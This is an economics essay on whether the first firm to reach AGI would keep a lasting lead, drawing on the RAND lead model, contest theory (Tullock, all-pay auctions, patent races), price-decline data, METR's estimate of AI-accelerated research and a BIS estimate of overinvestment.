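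### RAND's model of a permanent lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), works out when such mechanisms would make a lead permanent. Its model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (how much of it they can run). A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, matters when investment adjusts slowly. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gaps keep widening by themselves and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

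When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, two equations describe the race:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Here λx is the technology gap's effect on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. A value of −0.14 a year would halve the gap in about five years. The corresponding number for deployment, λz, is always negative in Sytsma's simulations. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much improvements in technology widen use.

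The gaps close if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. Suppose the leader is equally far ahead in technology and deployment, and each gap on its own would shrink by 20% a year. If each gap also adds 10% a year to the other, both shrink by 10% a year and the follower catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year and the lead becomes permanent, even though the follower is copying the leader and no AI is improving itself.

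A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it also opens another route to a permanent lead, because the leader can spend its higher income on more chips. In that case the gaps widen if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ),

where μ is the effect of the income gap on the growth of the hardware gap, and λh is the hardware gap's effect on itself. With λx and λh both at −0.2 and a very high β of 0.9, μ has to exceed about 0.036. In Sytsma's calibration, that means putting roughly 3.6% of national income into AI infrastructure each year.

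Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up with the leader. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and AI was improving itself in 96% of those runs. Of the remaining 4%, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on the feedback loop between deployment and learning.

These shares aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assumed self-improvement from the start. The values of β and ρ are also guesses, because no earlier technology provides a guide. A more useful result is that extending the leader's head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the follower caught up, and mostly made the permanent leads larger. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends much more on the feedback than on how far ahead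 the winner finishes.

The model also compares blocs of countries, not firms. The United States could pull permanently ahead of its rivals while competition among five American laboratories reduced their profits to almost nothing. Firms can catch up in ways that blocs may not be able to, by hiring one another's researchers, buying chips from the same suppliers and renting data centres from competitors, as Anthropic does from Google. But one firm can probably keep a discovery secret for longer than a whole country's industry can.

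### When a model's value depends on its rivals

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models competition between firms, treating an AI model's general ability as a kind of capital that a firm builds from compute and data. Compute and data each add little without more of the other. Unlike a factory, this capital loses value whenever a rival improves, because customers pay for a model's ability relative to the alternatives.

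Suppose two firms, A and B, share a $20 billion market in proportion to how capable their models are, and each model scores 100. If B raises its score to 150 and A's doesn't change, A's share falls from 50% to 40% and its revenue from $10 billion to $8 billion, although its model is as good as before. If A then catches up, both firms are back at $10 billion, and both have paid for the improvement. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

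The Red Queen effect gives every firm a strong reason to spend, but it makes any lead temporary. A firm that reached AGI and then slowed down would lose its advantage like any other firm. The exception in the model is when a firm learns from new user data faster than its old data goes out of date. Equal competition then becomes unstable, and a small early advantage grows until one firm takes the market.

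Zhang and Zhang support this with a calibrated simulation, but it includes only the mechanisms in their equations. It shows what would happen if user data were valuable enough, but not whether it is. OpenAI's experience since 2022 is a better test of that.

### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and for years had many more users than Anthropic, which gave it more data about what users wanted. Yet Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined revenue rose from roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 63% a year later. The first figure uses OpenAI's average quarterly revenue for 2025, and the second is rough because the firms account for revenue differently, but that difference can't explain a twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue. The comparison excludes Google, which doesn't report what its Gemini models earn.

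Anthropic's rise could be the start of a lasting lead. But someone who believed in 2023 that user data would decide the race would have expected OpenAI to win.

Technical leads have been short as well. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Larger open-weight models, which need more powerful computers, are only months behind. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't charge much for access.

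Prices show how quickly the rest of the market catches up. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

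The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It initially drops by 66% a quarter, so a task that costs $100 at launch costs $34 after three months and less than $2 after a year. After two years, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

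*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Test scores also leave out the retries and human checking that finished work often involves, and those costs may fall more slowly.

If prices for AGI-level work followed the same path, the first firm to offer it would have perhaps a year of high margins before it needed something better to sell. The path would change if the leader's research became much faster than its competitors'.

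### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

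METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further over the next year. But other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

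Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. This suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could copy some of what it has learned, in which case its lead depends partly on secrecy.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which covers the safety report for the laboratory's model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational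 investment.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that doesn't make the index rise faster. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it contains measurements.

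METR's finding deserves more weight than either as evidence about Anthropic, since METR took no payment and had access to internal data. The two laboratories may differ. If Anthropic has sped up and Google hasn't, Anthropic's lead should be growing. But Google could be a few months behind on the same path, and then the lead would grow when measured in capability and stay the same when measured in time.

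Suppose firm A is six months ahead of firm B when A's research doubles in speed, and B's research speeds up by the same amount when B reaches that level six months later. A is still six months ahead, but both firms now make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year, so the difference between their models has doubled. A can charge more for its lead, though B will still match each model six months after A builds it.

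If the speed-up compounds, A's advantage could become much larger before B catches up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation. Rivals have recently taken about a year to catch up, so under that extrapolation even an ordinary lead could be decisive. One year of faster progress is too little evidence to show whether the acceleration will compound, and METR measured tasks with clear answers, which are probably the easiest to speed up.

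### From a lead to a profit

A firm can have the best model and still earn little more than the firm with the second-best one. Suppose AGI does work worth $100,000 a year to a business, and an open model that costs $5,000 a year does work worth $80,000. The open model leaves the business $75,000 better off, so it will pay the leader at most $25,000. Without the open model, the leader could charge nearly $100,000. Even when the work is very valuable, the leader's profit depends on how much better its model is than the alternative.

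Customers can also leave, and most of Anthropic's can do so at short notice. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that loyalty to one supplier has limited appeal when prices fall so fast. A business can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to the best model, so the leader keeps only the tasks that need its extra ability.

Profits need not fall with prices, however. OpenAI made both models in the science test example, so it cut the price of matching its own earlier result 725-fold. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat because frontier laboratories are also becoming cheaper at every level of performance. Customers may also buy far more as prices drop. Zhang and Zhang expect developers to redesign their software to use much more computing, which would raise total spending on AI. Anthropic's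 revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, while the price of any given level of performance was falling.

The leader could keep much more of the value in markets where a small advantage captures most of the reward. A firm with a slightly better model might win nearly every trade on a financial market, or be the first to find a patentable drug. A firm with AGI might also use it to run its own businesses instead of renting it out. Competition between AI suppliers would then matter less, but the firm would still face competitors in each business, and they could rent the second-best model.

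### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. The rest goes mainly to consumers, through lower prices.

Nordhaus inferred the share of the gain that innovators keep from profits and productivity in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. If innovators had kept much of the gain, profits would have risen well above the ordinary return on capital as productivity grew, but they rose very little. The data were consistent with innovators keeping about 7% of the gain at first and losing about 20% of that profit each year as others imitated them.

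Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 9%, that is worth about $1,200 today. The inventor gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth about $26 today, or 2.2% of the total.

By the same calculation, if the inventor of AGI kept 50% of the value at first and lost only 5% of its profit a year, its overall share would be about 32%. If it started at 7% and lost 90% a year, as the price data might suggest for a single model, its share would be about 0.6%. A firm that keeps releasing better models captures more than that, but it also has to keep paying to develop them.

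Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, including innovations that nobody owned, and some firms kept a far larger share. The figure is a good reason to doubt that one firm would keep most of the value of AGI, but it is too broad to predict that firm's share accurately. If a laboratory could have AGI do the work and keep the method secret, imitators would have less to copy than they did with most products of the last century.

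Even 2.2% could be worth a great deal. World output is about $100 trillion a year. If AGI permanently raised it by a tenth, the gain would be worth about $120 trillion today at the same discount rate, and innovators' share would be about $2.7 trillion. But chipmakers, several laboratories and the researchers whose published work they all use would divide that sum, and the difference between finishing first and second would be smaller still.

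### Taxes and regulators

An ordinary profit tax does little to discourage the race if firms can deduct their spending at the same rate at which they pay tax on their winnings. The tax then reduces both by the same proportion, so extra spending breaks even at the same increase in the chance of winning as it would without the tax. A 50% tax on the winner's gains alone would halve the difference in payoff between winning and losing, so extra spending would have to raise the chance of winning by twice as much to break even.

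Governments could also break up the winner, regulate its prices or force it to share its technology. Sytsma leaves out such responses, along with alliances among those who fall behind. Government intervention seems more likely the closer one firm comes to taking everything, because a company that controlled most of the world's skilled work would alarm governments far more than one with 40% of a software market. The largest winnings are therefore probably the hardest to keep, unless AGI made its owner too powerful to regulate.

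### What a very large prize gap would require

The value of reaching AGI first depends mostly on how long the lead lasts. If the winner earned $500 billion a year more than the runner-up for only one year, winning would be worth about $500 billion more than coming second. If the lead lasted ten years, the difference would be worth about $3.1 trillion, discounted at 10% a year. To pay for itself, an extra $200 billion of spending would have to raise the firm's chance of winning by 40 percentage points with a one-year lead, or by 6.5 points with a ten-year lead.

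A gap of $10 trillion or more between winning and losing would probably require the leader's AI to speed up the leader's research by more than rivals could match through copying, hiring and their own AI. The leader would also need a government that let it keep the proceeds, and either customers without a good alternative or profitable uses of its own. The gap could also be that large if losing destroyed an existing business worth trillions. Past prices and market shares are evidence against a lasting lead, but they all come from a period when AI contributed much less to AI research than it does now at Anthropic.

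A firm can think such an outcome unlikely and still spend as if it were likely. Suppose its managers see a 90% chance that the prize gap is $500 billion and a 10% chance that it is $20 trillion. The average is $2.45 trillion, and more than four fifths of it comes from the unlikely case. At that average, spending the $200 billion is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. Managers who ruled out the $20 trillion case would need an increase of 40 points. If the managers are wrong about the 10%, they will still order the same data centres, and rivals who never shared their belief will have to decide how to respond.

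## How much will rivals spend on a contest with one main winner?

Each firm's best level of spending depends on what its rivals spend. Economists study this problem with models of contests, in which every rival pays its own costs whether it wins or loses. The American economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model in 1980 to work out how much companies would spend on lobbying for a government favour, such as a monopoly. Lobbyists only compete over who gets the favour, whereas AI firms also build something useful, which matters a great deal for whether the spending is wasteful. But Tullock's simpler case shows how much firms might spend because of rivalry alone.

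### Tullock's contest

The simplest model of the contest is a raffle in which firms buy tickets. Suppose two AI firms compete for a prize worth $1,000 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $100 billion, each has a 50% chance. If one then spends another $1 billion, its chance rises to 101/201, or about 50.25%. That increase is worth about $2.5 billion, so either firm would gain by spending the extra $1 billion.

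If each firm spent $400 billion, another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance of winning by only 0.06 percentage points, worth about $0.6 billion, so both would do better to spend less. They settle at $250 billion each, where the last $1 billion adds a chance of winning worth almost exactly $1 billion.

Together, the two firms have spent $500 billion, half the prize's value. This share of a prize that rivals use up in competing for it is called rent dissipation. The prize is fixed, and the firms would have had the same even chances if they had spent $1 billion each, so nearly all of the $500 billion is joint overinvestment.

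Tullock's general formula allows for any number of firms, n, and for spending to matter more or less than it does in a raffle. A firm that spends x has a chance of winning equal to

xʳ / (the sum of every firm's spending, each raised to the power r)

Let V be the value of the prize and S the sum of the rivals' spending, each raised to the power r. The firm's expected profit is

V × xʳ / (xʳ + S) − x

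It should stop when one more dollar of spending raises the first term by exactly one dollar:

V × r × xʳ⁻¹ × S / (xʳ + S)² = 1

If the firms are identical and all choose the same x, then S = (n − 1)xʳ, and the condition simplifies to r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1. Each firm therefore spends r(n − 1)V / n², and together they spend r(n − 1)V / n. With r = 1 and a prize of $1,000 billion, the formula gives these amounts:

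| Number of rivals | Each spends ($bn) | Together they spend ($bn) | Each firm's expected profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

As more firms join, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. Each firm still expects a profit, so it can be right to take part even when the firms' combined spending uses up most of the prize's value.

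### How much a lead in spending counts

The number r measures how strongly a small lead in spending affects the outcome. If one of two firms outspends the other by 10%, its chance of winning is 51% when r is 0.5, 52% when r is 1, 55% when r is 2 and 72% when r is 10. When r is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck or talent, and as r rises, spending comes close to deciding it.

Total spending rises in proportion to r, so two rivals with r = 0.5 spend $250 billion between them instead of $500 billion. But the formula holds only up to r = n / (n − 1), which is 2 for two firms and about 1.33 for four. At that limit, the firms' combined spending equals the prize. Above it, they would lose money on average. With four firms and r = 1.5, for example, each firm following the formula would spend $281 billion on a one-in-four chance of $1,000 billion, which is worth only $250 billion. A firm would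 do better to spend nothing, so identical firms can't all settle on that amount.

Matching a rival's spending doesn't always pay either. When r is 1 and the prize is $1,000 billion, a firm's best response to a rival's $100 billion is to spend $216 billion. Its best response to $250 billion is $250 billion, but to $500 billion it is only $207 billion, and if the rival spends $1,000 billion, the firm should spend nothing. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. That is true in this contest if both firms can choose only between $100 billion and $250 billion, but not if a rival might spend so much that competing no longer pays.

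### The prize gap drives the spending

Tullock's formula assumes that losers get nothing. If losers get something, firms compete only for the difference between what the winner and a loser receive. Suppose four firms split 80% of the $1,000 billion equally regardless of who wins, and compete for the remaining 20%. Together they then spend $150 billion instead of $750 billion.

The same $4,000 billion of value from AI can therefore lead to very different amounts of spending. The table shows four equal firms with r = 1.

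| Winner gets ($bn) | Each loser gets ($bn) | Prize gap ($bn) | Total spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,300 | 900 | 400 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast that AI will be worth trillions is thus not enough to predict a costly race.

Firms with an existing business to protect might together spend more than the winner gains. In the earlier example, a firm gains $1,000 billion if it wins and loses $3,000 billion of existing business if it loses, a gap of $4,000 billion. Four such firms would spend $3,000 billion in total, three times what the winner gains. On average, each would end up $2,750 billion worse off than before AI came along. Yet none would want to withdraw, because a firm that spent nothing would lose the full $3,000 billion.

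Derek Clark and Christian Riis worked out in 1996 how rivals behave when one contest has several winners. In their model, each firm spends once, a draw picks the first winner, and the remaining firms enter the next draw with chances based on that same spending. If four firms compete for a single place worth $1,000 billion, they spend $750 billion in total. They spend $583 billion if there are two places worth $500 billion each, and $361 billion if there are three worth $333 billion each. So a firm that expects two or three companies to dominate AI, as several executives seem to, has less reason to spend than it would in a contest with one winner, but it still has reason to spend a good deal to avoid being left out.

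### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid, and the highest bidder is certain to win the prize. Tullock's contest becomes an all-pay auction when r is extremely large.

No fixed level of spending is safe in an all-pay auction. If firm A spends $400 billion on a $1,000 billion prize, firm B can win by spending $401 billion, and A would then wish it had spent $402 billion. The bids keep rising until they approach $1,000 billion, where the firm that is behind would rather spend nothing. But then the other firm doesn't need to spend nearly $1,000 billion.

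The solution is for each firm to choose its spending at random. If B is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $1,000 billion, then A has a 30% chance of winning if it spends $300 billion and a 70% chance if it spends $700 billion. Either way, its expected winnings equal its spending. A has no reason to prefer one amount to another, and neither does B if A chooses the same way.

Each firm spends $500 billion on average, so their average combined spending equals the value of the prize. In any one race, the total could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $2,000 billion, and half the time it exceeds the prize's value. When that happens, the industry as a whole loses money, even though neither firm miscalculated. Adding more equal rivals doesn't change the average total, so four firms would spend an average of $250 billion each.

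The AI race doesn't look much like an all-pay auction. The hyperscalers announce their spending plans to investors, so their budgets are fairly predictable. Money hasn't reliably decided who leads, either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite its caution about buying compute, and Meta spent heavily but Llama 4 still disappointed users. These cases suggest that r is moderate, though nobody has measured it. It could rise if a leader's AI sped up its own research enough to make a small lead permanent, because a slightly larger budget at the right moment could then decide the race.

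### Unequal rivals and spending limits

In these models, rivals spend the most when they are evenly matched. Suppose firm A designs its own chips and can buy for $1 the same computing that costs firm B $2. In a raffle for $1,000 billion, both spend $222 billion, but A gets twice as much computing and so has a two-thirds chance of winning. Their total is $444 billion, down from $500 billion when their costs were equal. B spends less because each dollar buys it less computing, and A can spend less because B is a weaker competitor.

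A large enough disadvantage keeps a firm out of the race. If two equal firms have already spent $250 billion each, a third firm's first dollar buys a 1-in-500-billion chance of a $1,000 billion prize, which is worth $2. The third firm should enter only if progress that costs its rivals $1 costs it less than $2. Using an all-pay contest model, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) similarly found in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-take-all race. They inferred that the number racing to AGI is unlikely ever to be very large, which the leaders' current spending makes more plausible than it may have seemed in 2018. A race with few rivals can still be expensive, since even two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize.

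Spending limits work well in the raffle. If neither of two equal firms can spend more than $100 billion, both spend that much, their chances stay at 50%, and each expects a profit of $400 billion instead of $250 billion. A limit on one firm also restrains the other a little. If only firm B is limited to $100 billion, firm A does best by spending $216 billion, which gives it about a 68% chance of winning.

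In an all-pay auction between unequal rivals, however, a limit can raise total spending. Suppose there is no limit, and winning is worth $1,000 billion to A but only $400 billion to B. A never needs to spend more than $400 billion, because B never will. B would probably lose, so it stays out 60% of the time. On average, A spends $200 billion and B spends $80 billion, for a total of $280 billion.

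Now suppose a regulator limits each firm to $190 billion, and a coin toss settles ties. B now has an even chance of winning if it spends the maximum, because its rival can't outspend it. That chance is worth $200 billion to B, slightly more than it costs. Both firms spend $190 billion every time, and the total rises to $380 billion. A limit of $100 billion would reduce the total to $200 billion. So a mild limit can increase total spending in this kind of race by bringing a discouraged rival back in, although a strict limit reduces it.

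### People spend more than the theory predicts

Economists have tested these models by having people compete for money. Typically, each participant receives a small sum, decides how much of it to spend on a chance of winning a prize, and keeps the rest. A computer then draws the winner, using Tullock's formula to set each participant's chances.

Roman Sheremeta surveyed 30 contest experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013). In the median experiment, participants spent 72% more than the theory predicts. If AI firms overspent by the same 72%, two rivals for a $1,000 billion prize would together spend $860 billion instead of $500 billion. Four would together spend $1,290 billion instead of $750 billion, which is more than the prize is worth, so on average they would lose money by racing.

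People may misjudge their chances, but some also seem to enjoy winning. In an experiment that Sheremeta published in 2010, about 40% of participants spent money competing for a prize worth nothing.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small amounts of the experimenter's money, whereas an AI company has a finance department, and shareholders or lenders who can object to its spending. But participants usually play many rounds and tend to spend less as they gain experience, though often still too much. The firms racing to AGI may get only one round. The experiments are a reason to doubt that firms will limit their spending to the amount the formula gives, but the 72% is a poor guide to how much they might exceed it.

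### The BIS estimate for AI

*The AI investment race* (2026) applies contest theory to the AI boom. Its author, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, and each ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals' chances. Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with data from company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. In the model, debt and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, both make a bust more likely.

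Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount in a baseline described as conservative. The estimate rises to around three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers increase their purchases less when prices fall. In that case, new data centres mostly push down prices and move customers from one firm to another.

The four largest hyperscalers plan roughly $730 billion of capex in 2026. If that were 1.5 times the efficient amount, the excess would be about $240 billion. If it were three times the efficient amount, the excess would be about $490 billion. These figures are only an illustration, since the four firms' capex includes things unrelated to AI and the model doesn't measure overspending in a particular year.

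The difference between the two estimates shows how much depends on demand, which is one of the hardest things to know about a new technology. The efficient level of investment has to come from the model, because company accounts record only what firms actually invested. The paper's published summary compares investment with the "social returns from the technology", but it's unclear whether those returns include everything customers gain beyond what they pay. The summary also omits the number of firms, the value of r, and what makes the baseline conservative. *The AI investment race* cites Clark and Riis's paper on contests with several winners, so the dominant positions may work roughly as they do in the example above.

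The estimate is therefore good evidence that a contest among AI firms could plausibly produce large social overinvestment, but much weaker evidence that the excess is 50% rather than 10% or 100%.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same research to plot the AI sector's net surplus (revenue minus capex and debt payments) against total capex committed between 2025 and 2030, which ranges from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In the "AI delivers" scenario, firms receive all the revenue that the model expects. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing deals between firms fail. The BIS finds that the surplus falls as competition pushes capex up, and could turn negative in adverse scenarios.

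If the sector's surplus falls as capex rises, each extra dollar of capex brings the sector less than a dollar after debt payments. The firms are then jointly overinvesting, which can happen even if AI doesn't fail. A negative surplus would mean that, in hindsight, the sector as a whole had lost money. Neither result shows that society is overinvesting, because this measure of surplus leaves out what customers gain.

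Spending could soon reach the top of the range in the BIS's chart. The report projects that the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. If capex reached $1 trillion in 2027, as some analysts expect, and stayed there through 2030, the six-year total would be more than $5 trillion, though some of that would not be for AI.

Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, went a little further than the chart when he said that competition for market share may already have led to overinvestment (quoted in 金融界, *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险*, 2026). The model shows how this could happen, but not whether it has.

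### What if investment makes the prize bigger?

The main objection to applying Tullock's contest to AI is that the prize isn't fixed. Unlike most spending on lobbying, AI firms' spending adds to the value they are competing for, because data centres let more people use AI and research makes the models better.

Suppose four firms share a market in proportion to the computing capacity each has built. Their total revenue, in billions of dollars, is 40 times the square root of their total investment, so doubling investment raises revenue by 41%. With this pattern of demand, customers value the service at twice what they pay for it. The table compares three levels of investment.

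| $ billion | Best for the firms together | What four rivals choose | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total investment | 400 | 1,225 | 1,600 |
| Revenue | 800 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Firms' combined profit | 400 | 175 | 0 |
| Customers' gain | 800 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Total gain | 1,200 | 1,575 | 1,600 |

The rivals invest about three times as much as would maximise their combined profit, even though their spending enlarges the market. The last dollar a firm invests brings it one more dollar of revenue, of which 57 cents is new to the industry and 43 cents comes from its rivals. A single owner of all four firms would gain only the 57 cents, and so would invest less.

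But the rivals invest less than would be best for everyone. Customers gain from lower prices, and the firms ignore that gain just as they ignore each other's losses. The objection therefore refutes the claim that racing must be bad for society, but not the claim that it is bad for the firms.

This result depends on customers being able to use everything the firms build. If the other three firms just duplicate the winner's work, customers benefit only from the winner's $306 billion investment, which gives them a service worth $1,400 billion. The four firms together spend $1,225 billion, so the total gain is $175 billion. One firm could have provided the same service for $919 billion less, so there is a large social overinvestment.

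Different parts of AI spending probably fit different versions of the example. A data centre is still useful if its owner's models fail, because the owner can rent it to a more successful company. Training a model that nobody uses because a rival's is slightly better is closer to pure duplication, although the losing laboratory may learn something from it. Most of the hyperscalers' capex goes on equipment that could serve more than one firm's models. If there are enough customers to fill the data centres, that makes social overinvestment less likely than if the money went on competing research projects.

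Demand is the other main uncertainty. If doubling investment raised revenue by only 15% instead of 41%, the four rivals would invest more than five times the amount that would be best for them as a group, up from about three times. Rungcharoenkitkul also found that less elastic demand makes overinvestment worse.

AI itself might also stop the market from growing. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation could shrink the consumer market that rewards innovation. Workers spend most of what they earn, so if automation moves income from workers to further AI investment, firms might have too few customers for what AI can produce. In the BIS's simulation of this case, economic growth speeds up at first but later falls below its historical trend. This is one of four scenarios, and it depends on how much AI firms' profits rely on consumer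 spending. If it happened, a firm that had built for an ever-growing market would be competing for a limited one.

AI firms would have reasons to move quickly even without a contest, since profits are worth more the sooner they arrive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore separates the contest's effect on firms' decision to race from the effects of discounting future profits and of the danger each firm creates for the others. Without a separation like this, it is easy to attribute all the spending to rivalry, or none of it.

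Economists who use investment to infer how valuable AI will be can overestimate its value. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a study by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who assumed that firms keep building data centres until another one would earn no profit. From the size of the boom, they inferred that firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by 170%, and that AI will make up between 8% and 39% of the economy, depending on the scenario. This would be a sensible way to infer firms' beliefs about AI as a whole if every dollar a firm earned were new revenue for the industry. In the example with four rivals, however, the last dollar invested earns its owner a dollar but adds only 57 cents to the industry's revenue. Treating the firm's return as the industry's would overstate what that last dollar added by 75%.

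## Do patent-race models predict too much research?

In Tullock's contest, spending affects who wins the prize but not when. Spending more on research can also bring a discovery forward, and most discoveries are worth more the sooner they arrive. Patent-race models, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed gets the prize, take this into account. AGI wouldn't have to be patentable for these models to apply, as long as the first firm to reach it earns much more than the second.

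### The basic model

In the version by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for a success rate, which is the chance per year that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet. Its expected profit is

V × its own success rate / (interest rate + all firms' success rates) − cost

where V is the value of the prize on the day someone wins it.

Suppose two firms each have a success rate of 0.1 per year. Their combined rate is 0.2, so the average wait for the discovery is five years. At an interest rate of 10%, the delay reduces the prize's expected value today to two-thirds of V, which is 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2). Each firm has an even chance of winning, so before costs it expects a third of V.

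Now suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion, and each firm can choose between two kinds of laboratory. A slow one has a success rate of 0.1 and costs $10 billion. A fast one has a success rate of 0.2 and costs $130 billion.

| Laboratories | A's profit ($bn) | B's profit ($bn) | Combined profit ($bn) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 323 | 323 | 647 | 5 years |
| A fast, B slow | 370 | 240 | 610 | 3.3 years |
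| Both fast | 270 | 270 | 540 | 2.5 years |

A earns more with a fast laboratory whether B is slow ($370 billion instead of $323 billion) or fast ($270 billion instead of $240 billion). The same is true for B, so both build fast laboratories. This is joint overinvestment, because each earns $53 billion less than if both had stayed slow.

The extra spending halves the time to discovery. That raises the prize's expected value today from $667 billion to $800 billion, but it also raises the firms' costs from $20 billion to $260 billion. The fast laboratory is still worthwhile for a firm because much of its gain comes from its rival. If B already has a fast laboratory and A switches to one, A gains $30 billion and B loses $100 billion.

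### Paying once or paying every year

Loury's firms pay for their research once, at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reworking of Loury's paper under the same main title, assumed that firms also pay every year until somebody succeeds. Leaving out any initial payment, a firm's expected profit is then

(V × its own success rate − yearly cost) / (interest rate + all firms' success rates)

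This change reverses one of Loury's results. As more rivals join, each firm spends less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's. Even in Loury's model, the discovery arrives sooner with more rivals, because more firms are looking for it. The table shows one firm's expected profit, in billions of dollars, when all its rivals have fast laboratories. The one-off costs are the same as before, and the yearly costs are $10 billion for a slow laboratory and $70 billion for a fast one.

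| Fast rivals | Pay once: slow | Pay once: fast | Pay yearly: slow | Pay yearly: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 537 | 450 | 433 |
| 1 | 240 | 270 | 225 | 260 |
| 2 | 157 | 156 | 150 | 186 |
| 3 | 115 | 92 | 113 | 144 |

A firm that pays once should build a fast laboratory if it has no more than one rival, and a slow one if it has three. It pays the full $130 billion however likely it is to lose, so the fast laboratory is a poor investment when there are many rivals. A firm that pays yearly stops paying as soon as a rival wins, so its losses are limited. This firm can take its time if it has no rivals, because a delay then costs it only interest, but otherwise a rival could win the whole prize during the delay.

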